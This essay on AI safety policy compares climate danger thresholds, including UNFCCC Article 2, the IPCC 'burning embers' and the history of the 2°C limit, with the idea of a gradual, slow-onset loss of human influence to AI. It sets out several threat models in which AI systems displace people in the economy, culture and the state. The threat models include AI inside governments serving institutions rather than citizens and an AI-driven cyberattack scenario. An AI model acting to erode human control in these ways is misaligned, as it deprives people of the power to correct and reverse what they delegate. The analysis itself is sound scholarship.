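# Climate danger thresholds as precedents for slow-onset AI catastrophe

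## Slow loss of human influence and the question of where danger begins

Climate danger thresholds are levels of warming, greenhouse gas concentration or total emissions that scientists and governments use to mark where climate change becomes dangerous. The best known is 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The climate warms gradually, and most small increases pass without anything that people would call a disaster, so people had to decide how much warming to treat as dangerous.

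Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers fear a similarly gradual catastrophe. People would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small changes, most tolerable and some welcome, and no single event would mark the point of failure. Here, "slow-onset AI catastrophe" refers to this outcome, which has no agreed threshold. Governments have been arguing over thresholds for gradual climate change since 1992, so their record is an obvious place to look for a precedent.

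### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the fear that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. Influence here means people's ability, individually and collectively, to shape and correct outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures today deliver a fair amount of what people want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They put more weight on the fact that these systems depend on people. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread in. Institutions that ruin the people they depend on tend to fail. Nobody designed this protection, and it is easy to overlook because no society has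 ever been without it.

Cheaper machine substitutes for people would weaken human influence. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, because firms, ministries and individuals adopt whatever works better, and those that hold out fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so human wants and human work drive most of both demand and supply. If AI does the work, wages stop being households' main source of money, and households steer less of what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, but AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. The effect can also begin early, because firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to acquire it. Early signs may even be good. In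 one simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Their account of culture is more speculative. Beliefs and practices compete to spread, and until now they have spread only through people. This limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that destroyed its followers could no longer spread. That limit weakens once AI systems create, transmit and select much of culture. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies then adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak evidence for a claim about whole civilisations, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that the actual harm was small.

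The argument about the state has better historical support. Rentier states, which get most of their income from oil and similar sources rather than from taxing their citizens, can be less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would be in much the same position. Even while elections continued, AI could also take over the work of police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and help draft and interpret laws until citizens could no longer understand them without help.

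Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens around them. Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run activity outbids them for land and energy. It is harder to say where danger begins with relative disempowerment, because economic growth, crime rates and the efficiency of public services could all improve while it advances.

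Using one part of society to fix a problem in another can make other problems worse. For example, if the state redistributed the wealth that AI creates, it would solve the problem of lost income but further weaken citizens' political influence, because they would depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them for revenue.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew a more general contrast. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. On the usual view, which she calls decisive, an AI catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue its goal. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

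Her alternative is accumulative AI risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact, reducing society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have weakened institutions for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and financial markets, public order and international cooperation fail in turn. People usually treat most of these harms as AI ethics issues, separate from existential risk.

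Kasirzadeh likens this build-up to the rise in greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but together they may change the climate irreversibly. The comparison is sound as a description of how the causes combine, but it does not show that unemployment and manipulation can be added up in a common unit, as emissions can in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2).

Her catastrophe also ends differently from gradual disempowerment. It ends in a blackout that everyone notices, although the damage that makes the blackout fatal has already happened by then. The catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such event, so only theirs is slow-onset in the full sense. In both accounts, however, the time to act comes well before anything that would look like a disaster.

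Neither paper specifies when that time was. Kasirzadeh writes of risks crossing critical thresholds, and in a footnote she lists what setting one would require: risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating. She says that evaluating such thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper. Kulveit and colleagues list "key thresholds or tipping points" among their open research questions.

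Defining the endpoint helps a little in locating where danger begins. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses the routes by which AI could cause extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and the barriers that would have to fail along the way. It defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic means of restoring it. Humans might still be numerous and prosperous. Neither heavy delegation to machines nor a temporary loss of control qualifies, so long as people can still challenge decisions, replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

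Sienicki and Sienicki use separate symbols for the level of influence and the prospect of keeping or recovering it. The level at time $t$ is $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, which runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The prospect is a conditional probability:

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(\text{influence is preserved or restored} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is some hazardous process involving AI, which may be sudden or gradual. $H$ and $Q$ can differ. A country that had automated most of its administration, but kept the staff and the legal powers to take it back, would have a low $H$ and a fairly high $Q$. $H$ might be high and $Q$ low in a country where people still made most decisions while the institutions for reversing a mistake decayed. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for either quantity and no universal threshold, and they warn that low values of both would not prove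 that the loss was permanent.

A threshold placed at the endpoint would be worthless, because by definition nobody could do anything on reaching it. A useful threshold has to come earlier, while people can still restore their influence, so they would have to set it before they could be sure it was needed.

### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

A serious objection to the thesis is that it mislabels a concentration of power as a loss of human influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that humans own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners would still have the money, and their spending would decide what kinds of culture find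 a market. It is also unclear how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose their positions, since they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to strike a deal.

All this assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people in charge of it want. If it is, the critic expects a small elite to keep its power while everyone else loses theirs. In rough notes, the critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes a similarly confident claim about politics, that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

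Kulveit replied in the comments under the critic's essay that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on capital income rely on the state more than people who can also earn a wage. He also argued that consumers don't bring fixed preferences to the cultural market, because culture forms those preferences, and that formal power can become nominal. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the monarch no longer has much say in setting the duties or spending the proceeds. Kulveit expects AI systems inside a government to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally lead it.

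He also complained, in the essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, that the usual reassurances are circular. People who worry about the economy expect the state to help, people who worry about the state trust in culture and democratic institutions, and people who worry about culture look to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time. Legal safeguards face a similar difficulty. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the survival of institutions that protect humans depends on whether the cost they impose on an AI stays large relative to what it can produce.

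The example of the king is weaker than it looks because, as another commenter pointed out, the English crown lost its powers through rebellion, an execution and the overthrow of James II, rather than quietly. The critic seems to have the stronger argument about whether a small, well-advised elite would give up its own power. But most of the worry remains, because the critic agrees that nearly everyone else could lose their influence this way. A threshold would also have to track how influence is distributed among people, since total human influence could hold steady while almost all of it passed to a few hundred of them.

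The critic also argues that there is less reason to work on a gradual problem now, because people will have time to watch it, understand it better and respond. That is true of many gradual problems, but a slow loss of human influence may also weaken people's ability to respond. A society that waits for clear evidence may then be less able to act on it. Agreeing on a danger threshold in advance is one way to address this, because people commit to act while they still can.

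### Four things called a threshold

In climate policy, the word "threshold" has four meanings, and people often switch between them without noticing. All four need a control variable, the measured quantity in which the threshold is expressed, such as the concentration of CO2 in the air.

| Kind | What it is | Where the value comes from | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping threshold | A level of pressure beyond which a system moves to a different state through its own feedbacks | The system itself; researchers can only estimate it | The change carries on even if the pressure stops rising |
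| Negotiated limit | A level that governments agree not to exceed, such as 2°C | Judgement, informed by evidence | Governments have missed what they agreed; the system may show no sudden change |
| Precautionary boundary | A level on the safe side of an uncertain danger zone | An estimate of where the zone lies, plus a choice of how much risk to accept | The safety margin has gone; serious harm is possible but not certain |
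| Budget | The total that people can still add before reaching a given level, at a stated probability | A calculation from a limit that somebody has already chosen | The chance of staying within the limit falls below the stated probability |

Of the four kinds of threshold, only a tipping threshold exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The other three all involve a human decision that further research cannot remove.

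Kulveit and colleagues pose an open question that reads like a search for a tipping threshold, a point beyond which human influence is critically compromised. They argue that losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, which gives some reason to expect such a point, but they do not show that it exists or where it lies. Governments could agree on a limit without finding that point if they had something to measure and a shared view of what level is unacceptable. A precautionary boundary also requires a rough idea of where the danger zone starts. A budget requires the most, because each contribution has to last and add to the others. CO2 emissions do this closely enough for a budget to be calculated, but a decision that an agency hands to a machine this year and takes back the next does not obviously do so.

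### Five questions for each case

Whether a climate threshold could serve as a model for AI depends on details that the famous numbers tend to leave out. Asking the same five questions about each threshold reveals these details.

1. **What do people measure?** A threshold on temperature and a threshold on emissions can have the same aim and still work quite differently, because governments control their emissions far more directly than they control the temperature. For human influence, even the choice of quantity is open.
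2. **Who chose the value?** Scientists, diplomats and courts have different kinds of authority, and a number proposed by one group may come to bind another that had no part in choosing it.
3. **On what evidence did they choose it?** The evidence may locate a real change in the system, or it may only show that harm grows steadily, in which case the exact value reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.
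4. **What follows from a breach?** There may be a legal duty or a penalty, or there may be nothing at all. It also matters whether anyone can tell that the breach has happened, and how long afterwards.
5. **What happened in practice?** A threshold can be scientifically careful and widely endorsed, and emissions can go on rising regardless.

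## The 1992 climate treaty: danger declared without a number

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which they still negotiate. Article 2 commits them to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it gives no temperature, concentration or date at which danger begins. Lawyers call this kind of rule a standard, because the parties agree on general words and leave the interpretation for later.

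### What Article 2 requires

The first sentence of Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, sets the goal of "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level that would prevent dangerous interference. The target is therefore a concentration, rather than a level of emissions or a temperature. Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air, so steady emissions keep raising the concentration. In 1990 scientists estimated that emissions would have to fall by 60% or more just to hold CO2 at that year's level.

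In *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the article, Oppenheimer and Petsonk see practical advantages in defining the treaty's goal by greenhouse gas concentration. Concentration fluctuates less than average temperature, and it changes first, so it gives earlier warning. But, much like global average temperature, it is a poor guide to harm in any particular place, which depends on local heat, rain and sea level.

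In the phrase "dangerous anthropogenic interference", "anthropogenic" means caused by people, so natural swings in the climate do not count, however harmful they are. Article 1 of the UNFCCC defines the "adverse effects" of climate change as significant harm to ecosystems, social and economic systems, or human health and welfare. The treaty does not define "dangerous". An effect can presumably be adverse without being dangerous, but the treaty provides no way to tell when harm is serious enough to qualify as dangerous.

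The second sentence adds three tests. Governments should reach the safe level soon enough to:

1. allow ecosystems to adapt naturally;
2. ensure that food production is not threatened;
3. enable economic development to proceed in a sustainable manner.

These tests govern the pace of change as well as its final extent. The ecosystem test looks the strictest, because the word "naturally" seems to rule out counting on people to rescue a forest or a reef. The food test leaves open whether a good world harvest can make up for a failed regional one. The economic test can support opposite policies. The IPCC (2007) called it a "double-edged sword", since warming can damage development and so can expensive cuts in emissions. (The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.)

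### Why negotiators left the level open

The treaty's negotiators had numerical targets to choose from. In the late 1980s an international advisory group proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based on how fast forests and coastlines could respond, and experts later added a limit of 1 or 2°C on total warming. A 1988 conference in Toronto instead proposed a 20% cut in industrial countries' CO2 emissions by 2005. Participants chose that figure for its political and economic feasibility rather than deriving it from a safe state of the climate.

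Article 2 grew out of the environmental approach. At a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in 1989, the Dutch government proposed keeping climate change within "tolerable limits". Most delegations accepted this, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer, which led to the third test. Austria then had the long-term objective written into the declaration of a 1990 conference in Geneva. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, the Austrians wanted to avoid repeating a mistake in the treaties protecting the ozone layer, which set no measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere and so left nothing to constrain the interim targets that governments negotiated later.

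The final text states a goal but doesn't say how to measure it. *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, credits the treaty's adoption partly to intentionally ambiguous wording and the absence of binding emission targets. The ambiguity let people who disagreed about economics accept the same sentence. A former US negotiator told Oppenheimer and Petsonk that those who wanted to define danger solely in economic terms had "lost", because the drafters kept cost calculations out of the article that states the goal. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky reads the article as neutral, so governments could regard a change as benign if people can adapt to it.

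For years the parties avoided defining "dangerous". When the question came up in the early 2000s, China and the main bloc of developing countries objected to anything that might lead to caps on their emissions, and the United States called the discussion "premature". In an interview quoted in Grist's *Revkin rockin'*, Andrew Revkin, who covered climate for the *New York Times*, said that politicians find the word too risky to define and hand the job to scientists, who reply that the decision isn't theirs.

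### What scientists supplied instead

Scientists had a principled reason for that reply. In 2001 the IPCC wrote that research can provide essential evidence about danger, but deciding what counts as dangerous is a value judgement made through social and political processes. Two governments can accept the same flood forecast and disagree about whether the flooding is tolerable. The IPCC added that the basis for the judgement varies by region, because the impacts and the capacity to cope with them vary. In 2007 it described interpretation of Article 2 as a "dynamic process" that would shift with scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities.

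The IPCC offered governments a way to organise the evidence. Its 2001 report sorted climate risks into five "reasons for concern" and drew each as a vertical bar against global temperature, with colours that deepen as risk rises. The chart, known as the "burning embers", did not rank the five concerns or mark a dangerous level, because its creators would then have been prescribing policy (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009, *Assessing dangerous climate change*).

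*Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC "burning embers"* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2024) defines the chart's colours. Risk is moderate once scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. It is high when impacts are severe and widespread. It is very high when there is also significant irreversibility or persistent hazards, together with limited ability to adapt. Identifying moderate risk is largely a matter of detection, but calling impacts "severe" requires a judgement, so the chart already contains some value judgements when governments see it.

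Experts place the transitions in several rounds. Each gives an individual estimate, the group compares and discusses the estimates, and then everyone judges again. More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed to the assessment that the IPCC published in 2022, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, an explainer from Britain's national weather service. It gives these ranges, in degrees above pre-industrial temperatures:

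| Reason for concern | Rise to high risk | Rise to very high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs | Already under way in 2022 | 1.2–2.0°C |
| Extreme weather events | 1.0–1.5°C | 1.8–2.5°C |
| Uneven distribution of impacts | 1.5–2.0°C | 2.0–3.5°C |
| Global aggregate impacts, such as total financial loss or lives affected | 1.5–2.5°C | 2.5–4.5°C |
| Large-scale singular events, such as ice sheet collapse | 1.5–2.5°C | 2.5–4.0°C |

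The IPCC has lowered its estimate of the warming at which high risk begins. For large-scale singular events, its fifth assessment, completed in 2014, put the transition from moderate to high risk at 1.6–3.6°C. A 2018 special report lowered the top of that range to 2.5°C, and the 2022 assessment put the range at 1.5–2.5°C. Most of the change came from experts dropping the highest estimates, which is a good reason not to base a limit on the middle of an uncertain range.

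In judging the risk to the Amazon, for example, experts drew on observations of more tree deaths, bigger fires and weakening carbon uptake, and on climate models that projected further drying. They put the transition to high risk at about 2°C, with a range of 1.5–3°C. Deforestation also contributes to dieback, so temperature alone does not determine how close the forest is to collapse.

C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, reported in *The IPCC's Latest* (2022) that high risk started at around 2°C in every category. The bars in the IPCC's "burning embers" chart show risk building up over a range rather than starting at a threshold, and much of the harm comes before 2°C. *Threshold, budget and deadline* makes the fair point that the IPCC never explicitly prescribed a temperature above which warming becomes intolerable, but that the chart helped establish the idea that there was one.

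### Danger defined by experts and danger as people experience it

The embers rest on expert judgement, and some researchers objected to letting experts define danger. In *Defining and Experiencing Dangerous Climate Change* (2004), Suraje Dessai and colleagues distinguished external definitions, which experts derive from risk analysis, from internal ones, which depend on whether people experience or perceive themselves as unsafe. They argued that policy must consider both. Luers and Sklar, writing about how people judge climate risks, give an example of why a single threshold is hard to defend. If two people read the same assessment of mass extinction, the one who values the threatened species more will judge the loss more severe.

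The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought scientists should estimate what can happen and how likely it is, and policymakers should decide what is safe and fair. This keeps experts from presenting their preferences as findings, but it doesn't settle whose sense of danger policymakers should follow.

Oppenheimer (2005), in *Defining dangerous anthropogenic interference*, reached a similar conclusion about the limits of science by considering the major ice sheets. They could take centuries or longer to disintegrate, so personal experience is little help in judging the danger. Estimates of the local warming needed for the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C above 1990 levels. More research might not narrow that range in time, because scientists sometimes move towards a wrong answer for decades, which Oppenheimer calls "negative learning". He therefore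 argued for a precautionary reading of Article 2, based at first on the limited understanding already available.

Coral reefs pose the opposite difficulty. Mass bleaching was already happening, and people who made their living from fishing or tourism could see it, but Oppenheimer and Petsonk doubted that governments would define danger by such localised economic losses. Governments might agree most easily on the largest and least reversible dangers, or on the most certain and immediate ones, but few climate impacts fit both descriptions.

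Dessai and colleagues seem right that the people who bear a loss should have a say in whether it is acceptable. But those people's experience cannot be the only test for a slow process, because the decisive warming may happen long before anyone feels unsafe.

### A parallel standard for human influence

Governments could write a similar standard for AI. The wording below is an illustration modelled on Article 2, not an existing proposal:

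> Governments shall keep reliance on AI in the economy, culture and the state at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with human influence. They should do so within a time frame that allows human institutions to adapt, ensures people across society can still reverse what they have delegated to AI, and enables people to keep benefiting from AI.

The first test replaces ecosystems with institutions such as courts, parliaments and trade unions, which also adjust slowly. The second sets a minimum, as the food test does. The words "across society" rule out leaving that power to a small elite. The third test corresponds to the one on economic development, and governments would probably insist on something like it before signing.

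Some cases would be easy to judge without a number. Suppose a government lets AI systems decide every criminal trial and welfare claim, abolishes appeals to a human, and dismisses the staff who know how to do the work. This fails the second test because citizens could not reverse a bad decision, and a new government could not quickly return the work to people.

A harder case involves no such decree. Over fifteen years, firms and public agencies in a rich democracy hand most hiring, lending and budgeting decisions to AI. Anyone can appeal to a human, but few do, because the AI usually decides well and the reviewers nearly always agree with it. Labour's share of GDP falls by half, while state payments more than replace the lost wages. Parliament keeps up with events, but only with the help of AI advisers.

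Each of the first two tests can now be answered either way. Parliament has adapted, unless adapting means being able to manage without the advisers. The word "naturally" raises the same question for ecosystems. People can reverse decisions on paper, but each year fewer of them would know how to do the work themselves. The society easily passes the third test, and a government could cite that as a reason not to slow down. More data on appeals and skills would help, but observers could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether this society is in danger.

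Asking the people affected may also fail to settle whether their loss of influence to AI is dangerous. Climate negotiators could expect islanders to notice the sea rising, but these people are richer than before and might report feeling perfectly safe. Experts who overruled them would be disregarding people's own judgement in order to protect those same people's influence. Yet if AI has come to shape much of the culture, their contentment is weaker evidence that they are safe.

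The illustration also differs from Article 2 because "reliance on AI" has no agreed unit. When governments signed the UNFCCC, they did not know what level was dangerous, but they knew what they were measuring. Researchers could therefore propose rival values on one scale, such as the 350 and 450 parts per million of CO2 in *Negotiating to avoid dangerous climate change* (2014), a set of LSE lecture slides. An AI version of the burning embers diagram could have separate bars for the economy, culture and the state, but nobody could yet label the axis. Governments would have to choose what to measure before they could argue about what level is dangerous.

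An open standard can still be useful. Scientists knew from Article 2 which question governments wanted answered, and the IPCC designed the reasons for concern to help answer it. The treaty also required governments to review their obligations in light of the Article 2 objective, and in the mid-1990s they concluded that the industrial countries' voluntary aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels was inadequate. Oppenheimer and Petsonk recount that this finding provided the legal basis for the binding targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, although negotiators set those targets mainly by what seemed feasible.

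A standard for human influence could start the same sort of review and could immediately rule out the plainest abuses. In harder cases, it would postpone the choice of a limit, and until governments chose one, there could be no clear finding that any of them had broken the rule. Under the UNFCCC, governments did not adopt the 2°C limit until 2010. Such a delay does harm when a problem accumulates, because some ways of reaching a safe level are lost while governments deliberate.

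## The 2°C limit: how a number was chosen

Governments eventually interpreted "dangerous" as more than 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. An economist mentioned the figure in passing in 1975, advisers to the German government reached it by a short calculation in 1995, and UN climate negotiators accepted it at Cancún in 2010. Nobody derived it from a full assessment of the harm warming does.

### An economist's rough guess

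In the mid-1970s William Nordhaus, an economist from Yale, spent a year at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. He told IIASA (2019) in an interview that his work on climate change began when a climatologist who shared his office asked whether he knew about it. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, Nordhaus (1975) suggested keeping the effects of CO2 within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. Warming of more than 2 or 3°C, he wrote, would take the climate outside anything observed over the last several hundred thousand years. He measured this warming from the temperature of the 1970s rather than the pre-industrial one.

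Nordhaus's model needed a cap on the concentration of CO2, so he used a doubling as his standard rather than this figure. Scientists then expected a doubling to cause 0.6–2.4°C of warming. He also tried caps of 50% and 200% above the original concentration. On his cost assumptions, the cheapest way to meet any of the three caps required no cuts in emissions before the 25-year period centred on 2020. He called this way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and the standards themselves "rough guesses".

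Nordhaus repeated the passage in *Strategies for the Control of Carbon Dioxide* (1977) and added a graph of past and projected temperatures. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) identifies the graph as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit. Nordhaus had forgotten the graph when Carlo Jaeger asked him about it in 2010.

In 1990, *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), made a stronger claim about 2°C, describing it as an upper limit beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. But the report warned that warming above 1°C might set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses", meaning changes out of proportion to the extra warming. Even early supporters of the 2°C limit did not present everything below it as safe. According to SEI, experts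 agreed on the targets at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam, and the report treated uncertainty as a reason to review targets periodically, not to delay action.

### The German calculation

WBGU, a council that advises the German government on global environmental change, produced the most explicit derivation of the limit in a statement for the first conference of the UNFCCC's parties, held in Berlin in 1995. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), WBGU first decided how much stress people and nature could tolerate, then calculated which emissions would stay within that limit. Most earlier studies had started from emissions and calculated the resulting warming.

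WBGU began from two principles, preserving creation and avoiding unreasonable costs. The temperature limit came from the first:

1. The highest global average of recent geological history was 16.1°C, during the warm period before the last ice age.
2. WBGU added a tolerance of 0.5°C, which made the highest acceptable temperature 16.6°C.
3. The global average in 1995 was 15.3°C, which left a margin of 1.3°C.
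4. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit was 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

In one line:

$$(16.1 + 0.5) - (15.3 - 0.7) = 16.6 - 14.6 = 2.0\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

*Targets in International Climate Policy* (Otto and Held, 2022) points out that WBGU gave no reason for choosing half a degree. Without that half degree, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.5°C. In 1987, two German scientific societies had used a similar argument from past temperatures to call for a limit of 1.5°C.

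WBGU explained that it had drawn the acceptable range as generously as possible, to avoid exaggerating what climate policy had to achieve. A precautionary limit would normally subtract a safety margin rather than add one. Otto and Held nevertheless see the limit as an application of the precautionary principle, because WBGU recommended action without waiting for reliable estimates of damage. That is a fair description of WBGU's decision not to wait, though not of where it set the limit.

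The lower end of WBGU's range shows how little the method reveals about harm. WBGU also subtracted half a degree from the coldest average of the last ice age, 10.4°C, so on this test alone, a world slightly colder than that ice age would be tolerable. Jaeger and Jaeger make a similar complaint about Nordhaus's argument, since the natural range includes an ice-covered Europe and sea levels that varied by more than 100 metres. The planet's ecosystems survived these past temperatures, but that doesn't show that modern cities and farms could.

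From the second principle WBGU derived a limit on the speed of warming. It assumed that the world could just bear climate costs of 5% of gross world product, and that warming of 0.2°C per decade might cost that much. Published estimates for warming at about that pace were only 1–2%, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. WBGU also assumed that adapting would become harder near the upper limit. For a global average temperature $T$ between 15.6 and 16.6°C, the fastest acceptable warming was therefore:

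$$0.2\sqrt{16.6 - T}\ \ ^\circ\text{C per decade}$$

The rule on the speed of warming allows 0.1°C per decade at a quarter of a degree below the limit, and none at the limit itself. WBGU described some of its cost assumptions as an "educated guess". It concluded that, after about five years of transition, global CO2 emissions should fall by just under 1% a year for more than 150 years. Governments later adopted the limit without the rule on speed.

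### From Luxembourg to Cancún

The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a member of WBGU, told Carlo Jaeger that WBGU's 2°C figure was based on his own thinking. According to Jaeger and Jaeger, he also persuaded Angela Merkel, who chaired the Berlin conference as Germany's environment minister. In June 1996, she and the EU's other environment ministers met in Luxembourg and declared that global average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. John Gummer, who represented Britain, reported the meeting to Parliament (Hansard 1996).

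The United States resisted the 2°C limit for years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts that American diplomats reportedly removed it from a draft statement that Merkel had proposed for the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of large economies. The G8 accepted the limit in 2009. The same year, the Copenhagen Accord, a political text that the UNFCCC's parties only "took note" of, recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The Accord did not contain the national commitments needed to achieve this. Governments formally agreed to the limit at Cancún in 2010.

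The phrase "the scientific view" was misleading. In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) found that scientists had never plainly recommended the limit and that the IPCC cited it as a proposal from the European Union. Politicians and scientists could each point to the other as the source of the number, and neither had to defend it as its own.

Cointe and colleagues also explain why 2°C prevailed over other ways of stating the long-term goal. Before Copenhagen, negotiators discussed a set of linked targets, including a level for greenhouse gas concentrations. They could agree only on 2°C, which was the easiest to understand but also the vaguest and least directly binding. Governments could accept it without committing to a particular cut in their own emissions.

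### Three ways to read the limit

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three views of what the 2°C limit means. One, the catastrophe view, holds that 2°C separates safety from disaster. The limit would then be an estimate of a tipping threshold, and research could show it to be wrong. The evidence they reviewed did not support 2°C in particular. Computer simulations suggested that an important system of Atlantic currents would survive up to 2.5°C of warming, while studies of past sea levels suggested a limit well below 2°C.

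On the cost-benefit view, 2°C is the level at which preventing slightly more warming would cost as much as the damage it avoids. In 2008 Nordhaus put that level at about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. Jaeger and Jaeger then drew cost and benefit curves consistent with the Stern Review, a 2007 British government report that expected far greater damage, and on those curves 2°C looked quite reasonable. The method can support either number, depending on what one assumes about damage, the cost of deep emissions cuts and the weight given to future losses.

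The economic case for the 2°C limit seems to have been made after the limit was chosen. In 2005, the European Commission wrote that the limit's benefits outweighed its costs. But according to Jaeger and Jaeger, the figures it quoted would justify a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C, at least before future costs and benefits are discounted. The economist Richard Tol, who considers 2°C too expensive, also criticised the EU for appealing to cost-benefit analysis without having done one that supported the limit.

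Jaeger and Jaeger prefer to see 2°C as a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. They illustrate the idea, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, with a dozen strangers who are flown to Paris. Each will receive a million dollars if they all meet on Sunday at noon, but they can't communicate beforehand. Many would go to the Eiffel Tower, which works as long as everybody thinks of it, even if it isn't the best meeting place in Paris.

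This view fits the history better than the other two. The number outlasted several justifications, and governments with conflicting interests could all repeat it. Jaeger and Jaeger admit that 3°C or 2°F might have worked just as well.

The comparison with Paris fits the next step, cutting emissions, less well. None of the strangers gains by staying away, but a government can gain by leaving the expense of cutting emissions to others, so agreement on 2°C gives it little reason to do its share. Jaeger and Jaeger reply that some countries could cut emissions and prosper even if their competitors did nothing, and that others would follow once they saw this. If they are right, cutting emissions is closer to a coordination problem than it looks. But that depends on what clean energy costs, and the popularity of the 2°C limit is not evidence about those costs.

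### Is the number arbitrary?

Since climate risks build up gradually, critics could reasonably ask why the limit was not 1.8 or 2.3°C. Carbon Brief quotes Richard Betts, a Met Office scientist, who compares the 2°C limit with a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on the driver, the car and the road, but a separate limit for every case would be unworkable, so authorities use judgement and experience to set simple general limits. Jaeger and Jaeger use the same comparison. A town chooses 50 km/h over 47 or 53 because 50 is a round number, but it has good reasons for rejecting 10 and 100.

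Evidence can rule out most of the scale and leave a range within which people simply have to choose, which is a convincing reply to the charge that the 2°C limit is arbitrary. Brigitte Knopf and colleagues, cited by Otto and Held, defended 2°C in this way. They thought that a 1.5°C limit would be very expensive and that 3°C would probably mean crossing tipping points, and they did not distinguish between 1.9 and 2.1°C.

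The comparison with a speed limit also makes the climate limit look better tested and easier to enforce than it is. Road authorities have accident statistics from thousands of roads, and they can change a limit that turns out badly. Governments cannot try out several temperature limits and compare the results, because there is only one planet and its climate responds slowly. The police can fine a particular driver for speeding, but no single party controls the global average temperature.

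That last difference underlies the more practical criticism. Niklas Höhne, a policy adviser whom Otto and Held interviewed, said that the target helps nobody because people cannot tell from it what they need to do. He prefers a target of zero emissions, which any country or company can apply to itself. Oliver Geden, another adviser and a prominent critic of the limit, grants that 2°C structured the debate but thinks it has done too little to guide action. He doubts that most people know what the limit implies, and said it might have had 5,000 supporters if only those who did know had supported it.

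Others wanted to replace the goal. David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in 2014 that governments should drop it and track several "vital signs" of the planet, such as the heat stored in the oceans. Surface temperature does omit important changes, including ocean acidification. *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), a response to Victor and Kennel's critics, added that goals are meant to change human behaviour, so social scientists should help design them. Roger Pielke proposed a new treaty that would not mention dangerous interference and would commit governments to removing carbon from their economies.

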